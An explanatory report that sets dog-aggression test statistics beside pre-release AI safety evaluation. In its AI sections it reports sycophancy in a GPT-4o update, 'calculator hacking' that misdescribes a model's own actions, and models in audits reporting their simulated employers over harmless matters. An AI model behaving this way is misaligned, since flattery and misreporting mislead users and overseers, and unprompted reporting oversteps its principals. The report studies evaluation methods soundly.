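# Predicting rare aggression in dogs, and what it teaches about certifying AI models as safe

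## What is being predicted: dog bites, behaviour tests and the release of AI models

In a behaviour test for dogs, an assessor puts a dog through a fixed series of situations, such as a stranger approaching or a hand reaching towards a full food bowl, to see how it reacts. Animal shelters, breed clubs and trainers of working dogs use these tests to predict how a dog will behave later, and often their main worry is whether it will bite. AI companies face a similar task. Before a company releases a model to the public, its staff give the model a limited number of test prompts and judge from the responses how it will behave in use. In both cases, the assessor has to predict an uncommon behaviour from a short test, and the dog or model then enters settings the assessor has never seen.

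Researchers have published on the dog problem since at least 1991. Much of their difficulty starts before any test begins, with the word "aggressive".

### Growls, snaps and bites

In *No better than flipping a coin*, a critique of testing in shelters, Patronek and Bradley (2016) describe aggression as a mixed group of postures and actions within a dog's normal behaviour. The mildest are growling and snarling, which warn somebody to back off. Lunging and snapping are more serious, and biting is the most serious, though many bites cause no injury. The same dog may growl at one visitor and ignore the next. *A Retrospective Analysis of Dog–Dog and Dog–Human Cases of Aggression* covers biting dogs that came to the attention of the authorities in northern Italy. Even in these cases, most of the aggression towards people in private homes was defensive.

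Practically any dog can growl and bite, so whether a dog counts as aggressive depends on the definition, and researchers use different ones. *Owner‐Directed Canine Aggression in Thailand*, a 2026 clinical study, defines aggression as "repeated behaviour intended to threaten, intimidate or harm" and includes threatening barks. Read literally, this definition includes a dog that barks threateningly at every visitor and excludes a dog that has bitten once. Guy et al. (2001), in *Demographic and aggressive characteristics of dogs in a general veterinary caseload*, instead asked owners whether the dog had bitten a member of the household, and counted the bite even if the owner thought it was play or an accident.

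Theirs is probably the most representative survey of pet dogs. Twenty veterinary clinics in eastern Canada gave the questionnaire to their clients, 81.4% responded, and the answers covered 3,226 dogs. Owners reported growling or snarling in 41% of the dogs and biting in 15.6%. Among dogs under a year old the share of biters was 24.6%, by the National Canine Research Council's summary of the survey. Many of these bites were not what most people would call bites. When the researchers later questioned owners more closely, a good number of the supposed biters turned out to have only mouthed someone, often in play, according to the National Canine Research Council's *Growling, Snarling, Snapping, and Biting Behavior*, a literature review. (Bradley works for the Council, so the two are not independent voices.)

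Injuries are far rarer. Patronek and Bradley used two American telephone surveys, which estimated that dogs bite 4.5 to 4.7 million people a year, and a population of 52 to 63 million dogs. If each bite came from a different dog, under 9% of dogs would bite anybody in a given year, and under 1.5% would give a bite that the victim sees a doctor about. According to the Council's review, emergency departments treat about 339,000 dog bites a year, or one for every 900 people, and about one in 65 of those patients needs a hospital stay. The last two rows below are rough because they divide these counts by 63 million dogs.

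| What counts as aggression | Period | Share of dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Growling or snarling at a household member | Life so far | 41% |
| Biting a household member, including in play | Life so far | 15.6% |
| Biting anyone, however lightly | One year | Under 9% |
| A bite that the victim takes to a doctor | One year | Under 1.5% |
| A bite that leads to emergency treatment | One year | About 0.5% |
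| A bite that leads to a hospital stay | One year | About 0.008% |

Growling at the family is about 5,000 times as common as putting someone in hospital, although part of the gap arises because the growling figure covers a dog's whole life so far and the hospital figure covers a single year.

Definitions do not explain all of the variation between surveys. An English survey, *Aggressive behaviour is affected by demographic, environmental and behavioural factors*, counted barking as well as growling, lunging and biting, so it should have found more aggression than the Canadian one. But it found aggression towards family members in only 3% of dogs and towards strangers in 5–7%, compared with 26% towards strangers in an Iranian pilot study. The Council attributes the low English figures to self-selection, because only about 26% of the people who accepted a questionnaire returned it, and more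 than half of the sample were dog walkers or people at dog shows. Rates also vary with the target of the aggression. In *Comparison of Canine Behaviour Scored Using a Shelter Behaviour Assessment*, 5% of 107 owners reported aggression towards themselves, 28% towards strangers and 60% towards unfamiliar dogs. The Council concludes that no rate in the literature is close to reliable, which seems fair.

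Researchers who check a behaviour test by counting only bites that injure will have hardly any cases. If they count every growl in the new home instead, they will have plenty, but they may report that the test works without having learned anything about injurious bites. Growls could serve as evidence about bites if the dogs that growl were shown to be the ones that go on to bite, but Guy et al. did not report how many of their biters also growled.

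### Who tests dogs, and for what decision

Shelters test dogs to decide which ones to offer for adoption. A dog that fails may go to a home with instructions for managing the problem, or the shelter may kill it. Patronek and Bradley cite an online survey, mostly of small private organisations, in which about a quarter used a formal test and 60% of those had designed their own, so the standard for passing varies between shelters. One shelter fails a dog for a single growl, while another fails it only after several bites to the fake hand that the assessor uses to disturb the dog as it eats. Public safety seems to have been the original motive for testing, though Patronek and Bradley suspect that a formal test also eases the burden on staff who must choose which dogs to kill for lack of space.

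Breeders want to know which dogs to mate, and working-dog organisations want to know which to train. *The development and assessment of temperament tests for adult companion dogs* (Taylor and Mills, 2006) reports that their tests have long looked for traits such as "sharpness" and "courage", and sometimes for aggressive ability as a desirable trait. Courts and officials usually get involved after a bite and ask whether the dog had shown a dangerous tendency before. In American cases, a snap, a growl or a lunge may count as proof, according to *The “Dangerous Propensity”*, a page on Dog Bite Law, a lawyer's website.

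Errors have different consequences for these people. A shelter's false alarm can lead to a harmless dog being put down, whereas a breeder's removes one sound animal from the breeding stock. They share an assumption that Taylor and Mills spell out: that a dog has a temperament, meaning that it differs from other dogs in ways that are fairly consistent across similar situations. Without some such stability, a test result would not help predict how the dog will behave next month.

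### Setting the test result against later behaviour

To measure how often a test is wrong, a researcher needs to know each dog's result and what the dog did afterwards. Patronek and Bradley arrange these facts in the standard two-by-two table of diagnostic medicine. The table below uses their letters, with invented counts for 1,000 dogs, 100 of which go on to be aggressive.

| | Later aggressive | Not later aggressive |
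|---|---|---|
| Test flags the dog | a = 60 | c = 180 |
| Test passes the dog | b = 40 | d = 720 |

Every measure of the test's accuracy comes from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of aggressive dogs that the test flags | a/(a+b) | 60% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless dogs that the test passes | d/(c+d) | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Probability that a flagged dog really is aggressive | a/(a+c) | 25% |
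| Negative predictive value | Probability that a passed dog really is not | d/(b+d) | 94.7% |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, starting from what the dog is really like, while the predictive values are calculated across the rows, starting from the test result, which is all an adopter has to go on. The predictive values also depend on the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is among the dogs being tested (here 10%). Patronek and Bradley simulated this dependence, with discouraging results for flagged dogs.

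People use the phrase "false-negative rate" for two different quantities in this table. The 40 dogs that passed and later showed aggression are 40% of the 100 aggressive dogs (one minus the sensitivity) and 5.3% of the 760 dogs that passed (one minus the negative predictive value). A shelter manager could truthfully report either figure. It is clearer to call the first, b/(a+b), the *miss rate* and the second, b/(b+d), the *failure rate among passers*.

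Confusing the miss rate with the failure rate among passers nearly always makes the test look better than it is. If the shelter abolished the test and passed every dog, its miss rate would be 100%, but its failure rate among passers would be only 10%, the same as the base rate. Patronek and Bradley write that when a behaviour is rare there will be "few false negatives". That is true of the number of missed dogs and of their share among the passers, but the miss rate can still be high.

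Real shelters can seldom fill in the whole table. They usually turn away dogs with a known history of biting before the test, and they place few of the dogs that fail, so nobody learns how many of those would have been harmless. When a shelter does place a dog that failed, it tells the adopter how to avoid trouble, which makes it hard to compare that dog fairly with those that passed. Researchers can usually follow up only the dogs in the bottom row, those that passed. That row gives the failure rate among passers, but not the miss rate, which also depends on a. Patronek and Bradley think it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain proper values of sensitivity and specificity for a shelter test.

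### What an AI developer tests before a release

The AI models in this report are mostly language models, programs that answer typed requests and increasingly carry out tasks by operating other software. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tests at companies such as OpenAI, where it was written. Staff write some prompts by hand, generate others artificially, and select others from real conversations because they are difficult or severe. They use the tests partly to see how the model responds under stress, much as a provocation test is meant to bring out growling or biting. They also want to find out which kinds of misbehaviour the model shows and how often these will occur in deployment, meaning use by real users outside any test.

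Such tests look for capability, which is an agent's ability to perform an act, and propensity, which is its tendency to attempt it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. There is little doubt that dogs can bite, so a behaviour test assesses only their propensity to do so. AI developers have to examine both.

Misbehaviour in AI models also varies in severity. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos 5 for deception and for cooperation with a user's misuse. Williams and colleagues tracked a milder behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. They measured it in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from the model GPT-5.4. Like any bite statistic, this figure depends on a definition, because it counts the responses that a second model labels as calculator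 hacking according to fixed instructions.

The developer then uses the assessment to decide whether and how to release the model. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low". A developer can also limit a release. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because its capabilities had grown so much, and in September it released another model in two forms, with stricter safeguards in the version for the general public.

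The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict real-world risk. Part of the gap comes from conditions that nobody has observed. A model may receive a new tool a month after release, and users may give it tasks that no earlier user has. Similarly, a dog that has lived only with adults may meet a toddler for the first time.

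Developers can reduce this problem by making the tests more like real use. In deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues studied, the developer replays real past conversations with the unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that past conversations may not resemble future ones after a major product change or a world event. Replaying more conversations helps with rare failures in familiar conditions, but does much less for conditions that the old conversations do not contain.

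### Earlier comparisons between animals and AI

*AI Evaluation* (2014) already proposed animal test procedures as the first candidates for evaluating artificial animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses dogs to show how a badly designed test misleads. Early experimenters hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. The dogs often failed to find it, and the experimenters concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work indicated that the container had distracted the dogs and they were tracking it instead of the reward. Summerfield and colleagues draw their warning from attempts to teach apes sign language. Those attempts lost credibility after the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting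 the signs.

Lawyers have compared dogs and AI more directly when discussing liability. Nichols (2023) argues in *The First Byte Rule* that the rules on harm done by animals, particularly dogs, should also apply to AI. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them. Before this report, nobody seems to have considered the measured error rates of dog aggression tests alongside the problem of certifying an AI model.

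### Many dogs, one model

Forecasts about dogs and AI models differ in what they cover. A shelter forecasts the behaviour of many dogs, each of which will live in one home and meet a modest number of people. If the test misses a dangerous dog, one household and its visitors are at risk. Each dog is a separate case, so after a few hundred dogs a researcher can begin to estimate error rates.

A developer forecasts the behaviour of one model and then releases that same model to every user. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them sent one message to the same model, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen about 5,000 times.

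This changes how the two-by-two table applies. If each model counts as one dog, a developer has only a few cases a year, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Two products may not even be separate cases, since they can share one underlying model, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do. If each conversation counts as one dog, there are plenty of cases, but the developer is then predicting how often one model will fail, and under what circumstances, rather than which individual is dangerous.

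Copies of a model do not all behave alike. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), tool access, memory and system instructions (the standing orders that a business gives the model) can substantially alter an artificial agent's apparent character. A copy that can send email from a customer's account also has opportunities for harm that one limited to answering questions lacks.

The developer has a large advantage over the shelter because it can start the model afresh for each trial, so that one test doesn't affect the next, and can run as many trials as it can pay for. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, whereas Taylor and Mills worried that a test taking an hour per dog was too long for a shelter.

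## Provocation tests, and what dogs that pass them do later

Two provocation tests are common in American shelters. Sue Sternberg, a dog trainer, devised Assess-a-Pet, and Emily Weiss wrote SAFER for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA). Both put the dog through a short series of small annoyances, most of which could happen in an ordinary home.

### Assess-a-Pet, item by item

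*Investigating behavior assessment instruments to predict aggression in dogs* (Bennett, Litster and colleagues, 2012) describes a modified Assess-a-Pet with nine items. One person handles the dog and another records what it does.

| Item | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Cage | The assessor stands quietly in front of the cage, makes mild eye contact, then kneels and talks to the dog |
| 2. Sociability | The assessor ignores the dog for a minute, strokes its back three times, sits down and ignores it again, then talks to it |
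| 3. Teeth | The assessor lifts the dog's upper lips for five seconds, and tries to repeat this five times |
| 4. Handling | The assessor picks up a hind foot, tugs the tail and collar, touches the ears, wipes the dog with a towel, presses on its shoulders and hugs it |
| 5. Arousal | The assessor plays with the dog for 30 seconds and then stops |
| 6. Food bowl | While the dog eats, the assessor pets it with a fake hand, reaches for the bowl and pushes the dog's face away, three times over |
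| 7. Possessions | The assessor gives the dog a pig's ear, tells it to drop it and tries to take it with the fake hand |
| 8. Stranger | A person in a hat and coat knocks, comes in, makes eye contact and reaches towards the dog, then kneels and talks to it |
| 9. Other dog | The dog meets an unfamiliar, neutral dog on a leash |

A shelter described in *Results of Behavioral Evaluations Predict Length of Stay for Shelter Dogs* runs these items about three days after a dog arrives, the first at the kennel and the rest in a conference room.

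For each item, the assessor picks from a list of descriptions, some of which count as failing that item. Stiffening and slight growling are mild aggression. Intense growling, lunging and trying to bite are severe. A dog fails the whole test if it shows mild aggression in three or more items, or severe aggression in one. A dog with mild aggression in only one or two items is "borderline", and a dog that shows neither aggression nor interest in people is "unsocial".

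SAFER has seven items. The assessor holds the dog's head and looks into its eyes, kneads its skin, tries to start a game by touching it, squeezes between its toes, interferes with its food, takes away a toy, and brings the dog towards another dog. Scores run from 1 to 5 and come with advice instead of a pass mark. On most items, a 3 indicates fear, high arousal or stiffening, and the dog may benefit from training. A 4 indicates mild to moderate aggression, and the scoring sheet strongly recommends training or management. If the dog scores 5 on one of the first four items, the assessor stops for safety.

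### The Dutch tests

The best-known Dutch test is much longer. The Dutch agriculture ministry paid for research on a way to keep very aggressive dogs of certain breeds from breeding. Netto and Planta (1997), in *Behavioural testing for aggression in the domestic dog*, built a 43-item test around situations known to provoke aggression and ran it on 112 dogs, 75 of them from breeds they classed as potentially aggressive. Dogs that had bitten before the test differed from the others in how much they bit and attacked during it (P = 0.02), so behaviour in the test is related to biting outside it. But Bennett and colleagues think such a provocative test would fail too many harmless dogs in a shelter, and that few shelters would have time for it.

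Planta later worked on a shorter test, the Socially Acceptable Behaviour (SAB) test, with 16 items. Gobbo and Zupan Šemrov used it on 30 police dogs and pets in *Dogs Exhibiting High Levels of Aggressive Reactivity Show Impaired Self-Control Abilities* (2022). Testers open an umbrella in front of the dog and rattle metal cans, and three of them surround it, first slowly and then fast. The owner holds the leash for seven items and leaves the dog tied up for the next eight. On each item, the dog scores 0 for no aggression, 1 for threats and 2 for snapping or biting, and its highest score decides its category.

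Gobbo and Zupan Šemrov cite a validation of the SAB test in which dogs' behaviour during the test was strongly associated with their past and future behaviour. But Joanne van der Borg of Wageningen University, who evaluated the test in 2010 and devised the 0-1-2 scoring, concluded that it had only a one-in-three chance of success and wanted more items added to find more of the dogs that bite, according to Softpedia's *The Dog Aggression Test Needs Improvement*. If success here means identifying a dog that bites, the test misses about two thirds of them.

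Both evaluations could be right. In a 2019 review, Patronek, Bradley and their colleague Elizabeth Arps distinguish predictive validity from predictive ability, as the National Canine Research Council's *What is the evidence for reliability and validity of behavior evaluations* explains. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with later behaviour across a group of dogs. Predictive ability is how often the test is right about an individual dog. In a large enough group, even a weak correlation becomes statistically significant, though the test is still wrong about a large share of the dogs.

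### Testing dogs with a known history

Bennett and colleagues got around the lack of follow-up on failed dogs by testing pets. The owners of 67 dogs filled in the C-BARQ, a standard questionnaire that scores a dog's aggression in various situations from 0 to 4, where 4 means snapping, biting or trying to bite. A dog counted as aggressive if it scored 2 or more on any question about aggression towards strangers, its owner or other dogs, a low threshold that growling can be enough to meet. Assessors who did not know the dogs' histories then gave each dog both SAFER and the modified Assess-a-Pet, in random order.

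| | SAFER | Modified Assess-a-Pet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 73% |
| Specificity | 50% | 59% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 27% |
| Share of harmless dogs flagged | 50% | 41% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence limits) | 1.5 (0.5 to 4.2) | 4.1 (1.4 to 11.7) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a flag for an aggressive dog with the odds for a harmless one, so a useless test has an odds ratio of 1. The confidence interval for SAFER's odds ratio includes 1. SAFER flagged 60% of the aggressive dogs and half of the harmless ones, so a shelter that flagged dogs at random would do nearly as well. The modified Assess-a-Pet did better but passed more than a quarter of the aggressive dogs.

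These results count a dog as flagged if it did anything worrying, including a SAFER score of 3 for fear or a "borderline" on Assess-a-Pet. If only outright aggression counts, Bennett and colleagues' figures show that SAFER flags 13 of 45 aggressive dogs (29%) and 6 of 22 harmless ones (27%), so it barely distinguishes the two groups. If only an outright "fail" counts, Assess-a-Pet flags 7 of the 45 (16%) and 2 of the 22 (9%). A shelter that turned away only the dogs that failed would have offered the other 38 aggressive dogs for adoption.

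The tests did somewhat better on dogs whose owners reported snapping, biting or attempts to bite. At the lower threshold, each test flagged 18 of these 24 dogs (75%).

The study is a limited guide to shelters because it is small and compares the tests with past behaviour instead of later behaviour. About 85% of the dogs lacked at least one score on the food item because they were not interested in the food, so Bennett and colleagues could say little about food guarding. The National Canine Research Council expects the tests to do even worse when a dog moves from a shelter to a new household after being tested. This is plausible, but the study cannot show it because its dogs lived at home.

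### One failed item, or several

A shelter has to combine the results of seven or nine test items into one decision. Under an "any" rule, a dog fails the test if it fails a single item, and under an "all" rule, only if it fails every item. The "any" rule misses few aggressive dogs, but each extra item gives a harmless dog another chance to fail. The "all" rule almost never fails a harmless dog, but it also misses almost every aggressive one.

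Suppose the items are independent, and that item *i* flags a share *sᵢ* of aggressive dogs and a share *fᵢ* of harmless dogs. With *n* items:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ) | (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ) |
| All | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | 1 − f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ |

Most real rules lie in between. Bennett and colleagues counted how many Assess-a-Pet items each of 61 dogs failed, and worked out the error rates for each possible threshold. The table below sets their results beside an imaginary test with eight independent items, each of which flags 23% of aggressive dogs and 10% of harmless ones. (It has eight items because they left the food item out of their totals.)

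| Items a dog must fail to fail the test | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Imaginary sensitivity | Imaginary specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 88% | 42% | 88% | 43% |
| 2 or more | 62% | 79% | 58% | 81% |
| 3 or more | 26% | 89% | 27% | 96% |
| 4 or more | 10% | 100% | 9% | 99% |

The 23% and 10% are only values that fit, and other combinations might fit as well. Still, the match suggests that Assess-a-Pet behaves like a collection of individually weak items. If the imaginary test failed only dogs that failed every item, it would catch about eight of every million aggressive dogs.

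Raising the threshold from one failed item to two cuts false alarms from 58% of harmless dogs to 21%, but raises the miss rate from 12% to 38%. Bennett and colleagues suggest that each shelter choose its threshold according to which error it fears more. A shelter would need better items, or more items that measure something new, to reduce both errors. Adding similar items may not help much, because real items are not independent. Bennett and colleagues point out that a stranger runs the whole test, so a dog that is terrified of strangers may react to the person on many items, whatever they are meant to measure.

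### What the passers did at home

For *Aggressive behavior in adopted dogs that passed a temperament test* (2007), Christensen, Scarlett, Campagna and Houpt telephoned people who had adopted dogs from one shelter within the previous 13 months. All 66 dogs had passed the shelter's test, but 27 (40.9%) had since lunged, growled, snapped or bitten, according to Journey Dog Training's *Dogs That Passed Temperament Testing in Shelters May Show Aggression*. Including barking raises the number to 47 (71.2%).

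The 40.9% failure rate among dogs that passed combines bites with growls, so it is not a bite rate. It also includes aggression towards other dogs and towards prey, which tended to be stronger than territorial aggression. The 66 dogs are only 24% of the 279 the shelter had placed. If none of the other 213 was aggressive, the true figure would be 10%, and if all of them were, it would be 86%. Neither extreme is likely, but owners with a difficult dog may be more or less willing than other owners to talk about it.

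The study also has no comparison group, which is a bigger problem. Guy et al. found that 41% of ordinary dogs at veterinary clinics had growled or snarled at a member of the household. The two surveys count different things and the match with this study's 40.9% is a coincidence, but it shows that the figure means little by itself. The test was useful if, say, 60% of the shelter's dogs would have been aggressive had it placed them all untested, but it made no difference if the figure would have been 41% anyway.

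It is also unclear how far the result applies to Assess-a-Pet. VIN's *Pet Selection and Temperament Testing* identifies Assess-a-Pet as the test these dogs had passed, but the shelter's version included loud noises, a cat in a cage and a toddler-sized doll, none of which is among the nine items above.

### A worked example with food guarding

Dogs that failed a test can be compared with dogs that passed only if they are also placed in homes. Marder and colleagues did this in 2013 for food guarding, which means growling, snapping or biting when somebody interferes with the dog's food. The National Canine Research Council's *Summary & Analysis* gives their totals and predictive values, which are enough to calculate the four cells of the two-by-two table.

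| | Guarded food at home | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flagged the dog | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Test passed the dog | 17 | 60 | 77 |
| Total | 28 | 69 | 97 |

The test flagged 11 of the 28 dogs that guarded after adoption, a sensitivity of 39% and a miss rate of 61%. Of the 77 dogs that passed, 17 (22%) guarded. The other 78% did not, but 71% of all the dogs didn't guard either, so a pass improved an adopter's chances by only seven percentage points. A flag was more informative, since it raised the probability of guarding from 29% to 55%. If the shelter had refused to place the flagged dogs, it would have kept 11 guarders and 9 non-guarders out of homes, and still sent 17 guarders to new owners.

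The test is probably better at finding serious cases than these numbers indicate. The shelter did not offer dogs for adoption if they guarded severely during the test, and those dogs may have been the easiest to predict. It also told adopters of flagged dogs about the result and how to handle guarding, which may have prevented some of it at home. Only 43% of adopters responded, although the response rate was similar for flagged and passed dogs.

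The guarding was mostly trivial. Of the 28 guarders, 82% did nothing worse than growl or show their teeth, and 93% guarded only rarely. Of the 97 owners, 93 said that their dog was not food-aggressive and the other four were unsure. By the owners' definition, the test's positive predictive value was zero. According to Tufts University's account of the study, Marder's team (which included Patronek) still sees "great value" in behaviour tests, provided that shelters interpret a failure on the food test with caution.

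Mohan-Gibbons, Weiss and Slater (2012), in *Preliminary Investigation of Food Guarding Behavior in Shelter Dogs*, found even less guarding. They followed 96 dogs that had guarded food in the shelter's test, and reached 66 of the adopters at least once. By the third week only five dogs had guarded anything, usually a toy or a chew. The dogs in the study had passed every other item, and their adopters had instructions for avoiding trouble, so the result is better evidence about managed dogs than about the test. *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles* compares tests of this kind with previous owners' reports of guarding.

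A later experiment tested whether shelters need the food item. Nine shelters ran their usual tests for two months, then dropped the food item for two months. According to the National Canine Research Council, the share of dogs that staff identified as severe guarders did not change, because staff noticed the guarding anyway or heard about it from previous owners. Bites and injuries did not increase. Overall returns rose by 3%, but food guarders were no more likely to be returned than before. This seems the most useful evidence for a shelter, because it shows how much the food item adds to what staff already know.

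The best case for testing comes from Bollen and Horowitz (2008), in *Behavioral evaluation and demographic information in the assessment of aggressiveness*. After their shelter introduced Assess-a-Pet, the share of adopted dogs returned fell from 19% to 14%. Failing the test was also the strongest sign that a dog had a history of aggression, with an odds ratio of about 12. But the tester knew which dogs had arrived because of aggression, which could have affected how she handled and scored them. In the blinded study by Bennett and colleagues, the odds ratio was 4.1. The fall in returns is harder to dismiss, though other things at the shelter may have changed between the two years.

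### Repeating the test

Evidence is mixed on whether dogs get the same result when retested. When Netto and Planta tested 37 dogs twice, the two scores for biting and attacking correlated fairly well (0.68).

*Development of the behavioural assessment for re-homing K9's (B.A.R.K.) protocol* (Mornement, Coleman and colleagues, 2014) reports weaker results for a new test of 12 items based on everyday situations. Different raters mostly agreed about a dog, but a dog's scores were only weakly consistent when the test was repeated, except on fear. Among dogs that passed and went to new homes, only the scores for fear and friendliness predicted later behaviour, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.49. *Evaluation of the Predictive Validity of the Behavioural Assessment for Re-Homing K9's* (Mornement, Coleman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed the adopters of 74 dogs. Almost 25% said their dog had growled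 at, snapped at or tried to bite a person, and the test had not predicted which dogs would be aggressive.

Poulsen, Lisle and Phillips (2010), in *An Evaluation of a Behaviour Assessment*, visited 39 adopted dogs in Queensland and repeated the shelter's test in the dogs' yards, on average 81 days after the original. Total scores on the two tests had a correlation of only 0.29. Reactions to noise, toys and food were somewhat consistent between the two tests, but reactions to a stranger stroking, patting or hugging the dog or opening its mouth were not. The true correlation may be higher, because all 39 dogs had passed the first test and so had fairly similar scores on it.

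Results can also depend on where the test takes place. Donaldson's 2010 doctoral dissertation at Washington State University, *Behavioral assessment of aggression towards humans in the domestic dog*, examined a test used in a programme that moves dogs between shelters. Repeat tests agreed within a shelter but not between shelters. None of the 17 published studies in the 2019 review by Patronek, Bradley and Arps had measured agreement between shelters. The test did not reliably predict whether adopters would report aggression towards people, but dogs that failed were more likely to be put down for it later. Using a different test, Donaldson found that snapping, whirling and stiffening were associated with later bites to strangers among dogs that came back to the shelter. So specific behaviours may provide information that an overall pass or fail leaves out.

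Some of the inconsistency comes from the scorers. In a British study that the National Canine Research Council describes, 40 staff members at a dog charity watched videos of 20 dogs. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.46 for nervousness during handling. It was lowest, at 0.04, for "fear-aggressive" behaviour, which could lead to a dog being put down.

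Maddie's Fund (2018), an animal welfare foundation, reported that even the ASPCA, which publishes SAFER, held that a test in a shelter does not reliably show whether a dog will be safe in a home. The ASPCA recommends that shelters rely on several observations over time.

### Provoking AI models

The simplest provocation test for an AI model is a test battery, a fixed list of prompts. It makes models easy to compare, but it only contains situations that somebody thought of in advance.

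Automated auditing tools can improvise tests. Anthropic released one, called Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation, such as one where the model might deceive its employer. An AI model called the auditor plays the user, invents any documents and software the scene requires, and talks to the model under test over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A separate model, the judge, scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and other faults. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 starting instructions, Anthropic found that some models tried to report their simulated employers even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

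Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, tests for one behaviour at a time. It uses a description of the behaviour to generate many scenarios that might provoke it, then reports how often the behaviour appears. Because this is a rate per provocation, the developer cannot treat it as a rate per conversation in deployment. Similarly, a dog that fails three of nine Assess-a-Pet items won't necessarily growl at a third of the people it meets.

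Anthropic checked Bloom by instructing models to show ten different odd behaviours, then running Bloom on each of them and on the ordinary model. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases, and in the tenth a manual check showed that the ordinary model behaved in much the same way. Shelters can't check their tests like this because they can't produce biting dogs on demand. However, planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in training, so Bloom's true sensitivity could be lower.

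A large audit resembles an "any" rule with thousands of items. If the judge wrongly flags one transcript in 100, 1,000 transcripts from a faultless model will produce about ten false alarms. This is tolerable because staff can read the flagged transcripts and rerun the scenarios.

For this reason, a failure found in an audit is stronger evidence than a clean run. If a developer believes that its model never helps users commit fraud, one genuine transcript of it doing so proves the belief wrong. A thousand clean transcripts would not prove it right, because the scenarios may have lacked the right trigger or the judge may have overlooked a failure. Still, a failure in an audit reveals little about how often users will see it. Nine of Marder's 20 flagged dogs never guarded food at home, and a model that fails under an auditor's pressure may seldom meet that kind of pressure in use.

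### A model that passed: GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they did not single out sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

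OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of training changes. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had given a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with users was also poorly suited to finding the fault, since people tend to like flattery.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In the two-by-two table, the update counts as a miss. SAFER also missed aggressive dogs, but it had items designed to find them. OpenAI had no item for sycophancy, so a stricter pass mark would not have helped.

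OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behavioural problems even when the numbers looked good. Patronek and Bradley go further. They advise shelters to drop the formal tests and have staff spend the time walking dogs, playing with them and introducing them to people, while watching how the dogs behave.

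## What a pass or a fail is worth when the behaviour is rare

Patronek and Bradley advise dropping formal tests. They argue that if few of the dogs tested are aggressive, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate test will be false, and that no likely improvement in the tests would change this. The calculation behind their argument uses only the test's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate of aggression.

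### From error rates to predictive values

Let *p* be the base rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Of all the dogs tested, a share *p* × *Se* are aggressive dogs that the test flags, and a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) are harmless dogs that it flags by mistake. The positive predictive value is the fraction of flagged dogs that are aggressive, which is the first share divided by the sum of the two. The negative predictive value is the fraction of passing dogs that are harmless.

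| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | *p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)] |
| Negative predictive value | (1 − *p*) × *Sp* / [(1 − *p*) × *Sp* + *p* × (1 − *Se*)] |

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a dog is aggressive by *Se* / (1 − *Sp*). In the earlier example of 1,000 dogs, a flag triples the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%, as before.

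### A simulated shelter

Patronek and Bradley used a base rate of 16% for the share of shelter dogs that would growl, snap or bite in a way that troubled an owner. The figure comes from a telephone survey of 391 people who had given up a dog. Of these, 46% blamed a problem with the pet, and 35% of that group called the problem aggression. Three other sources gave lower figures, from 11% to 15%, and shelters turn away many known biters before testing, so Patronek and Bradley consider 16% generous to the tests.

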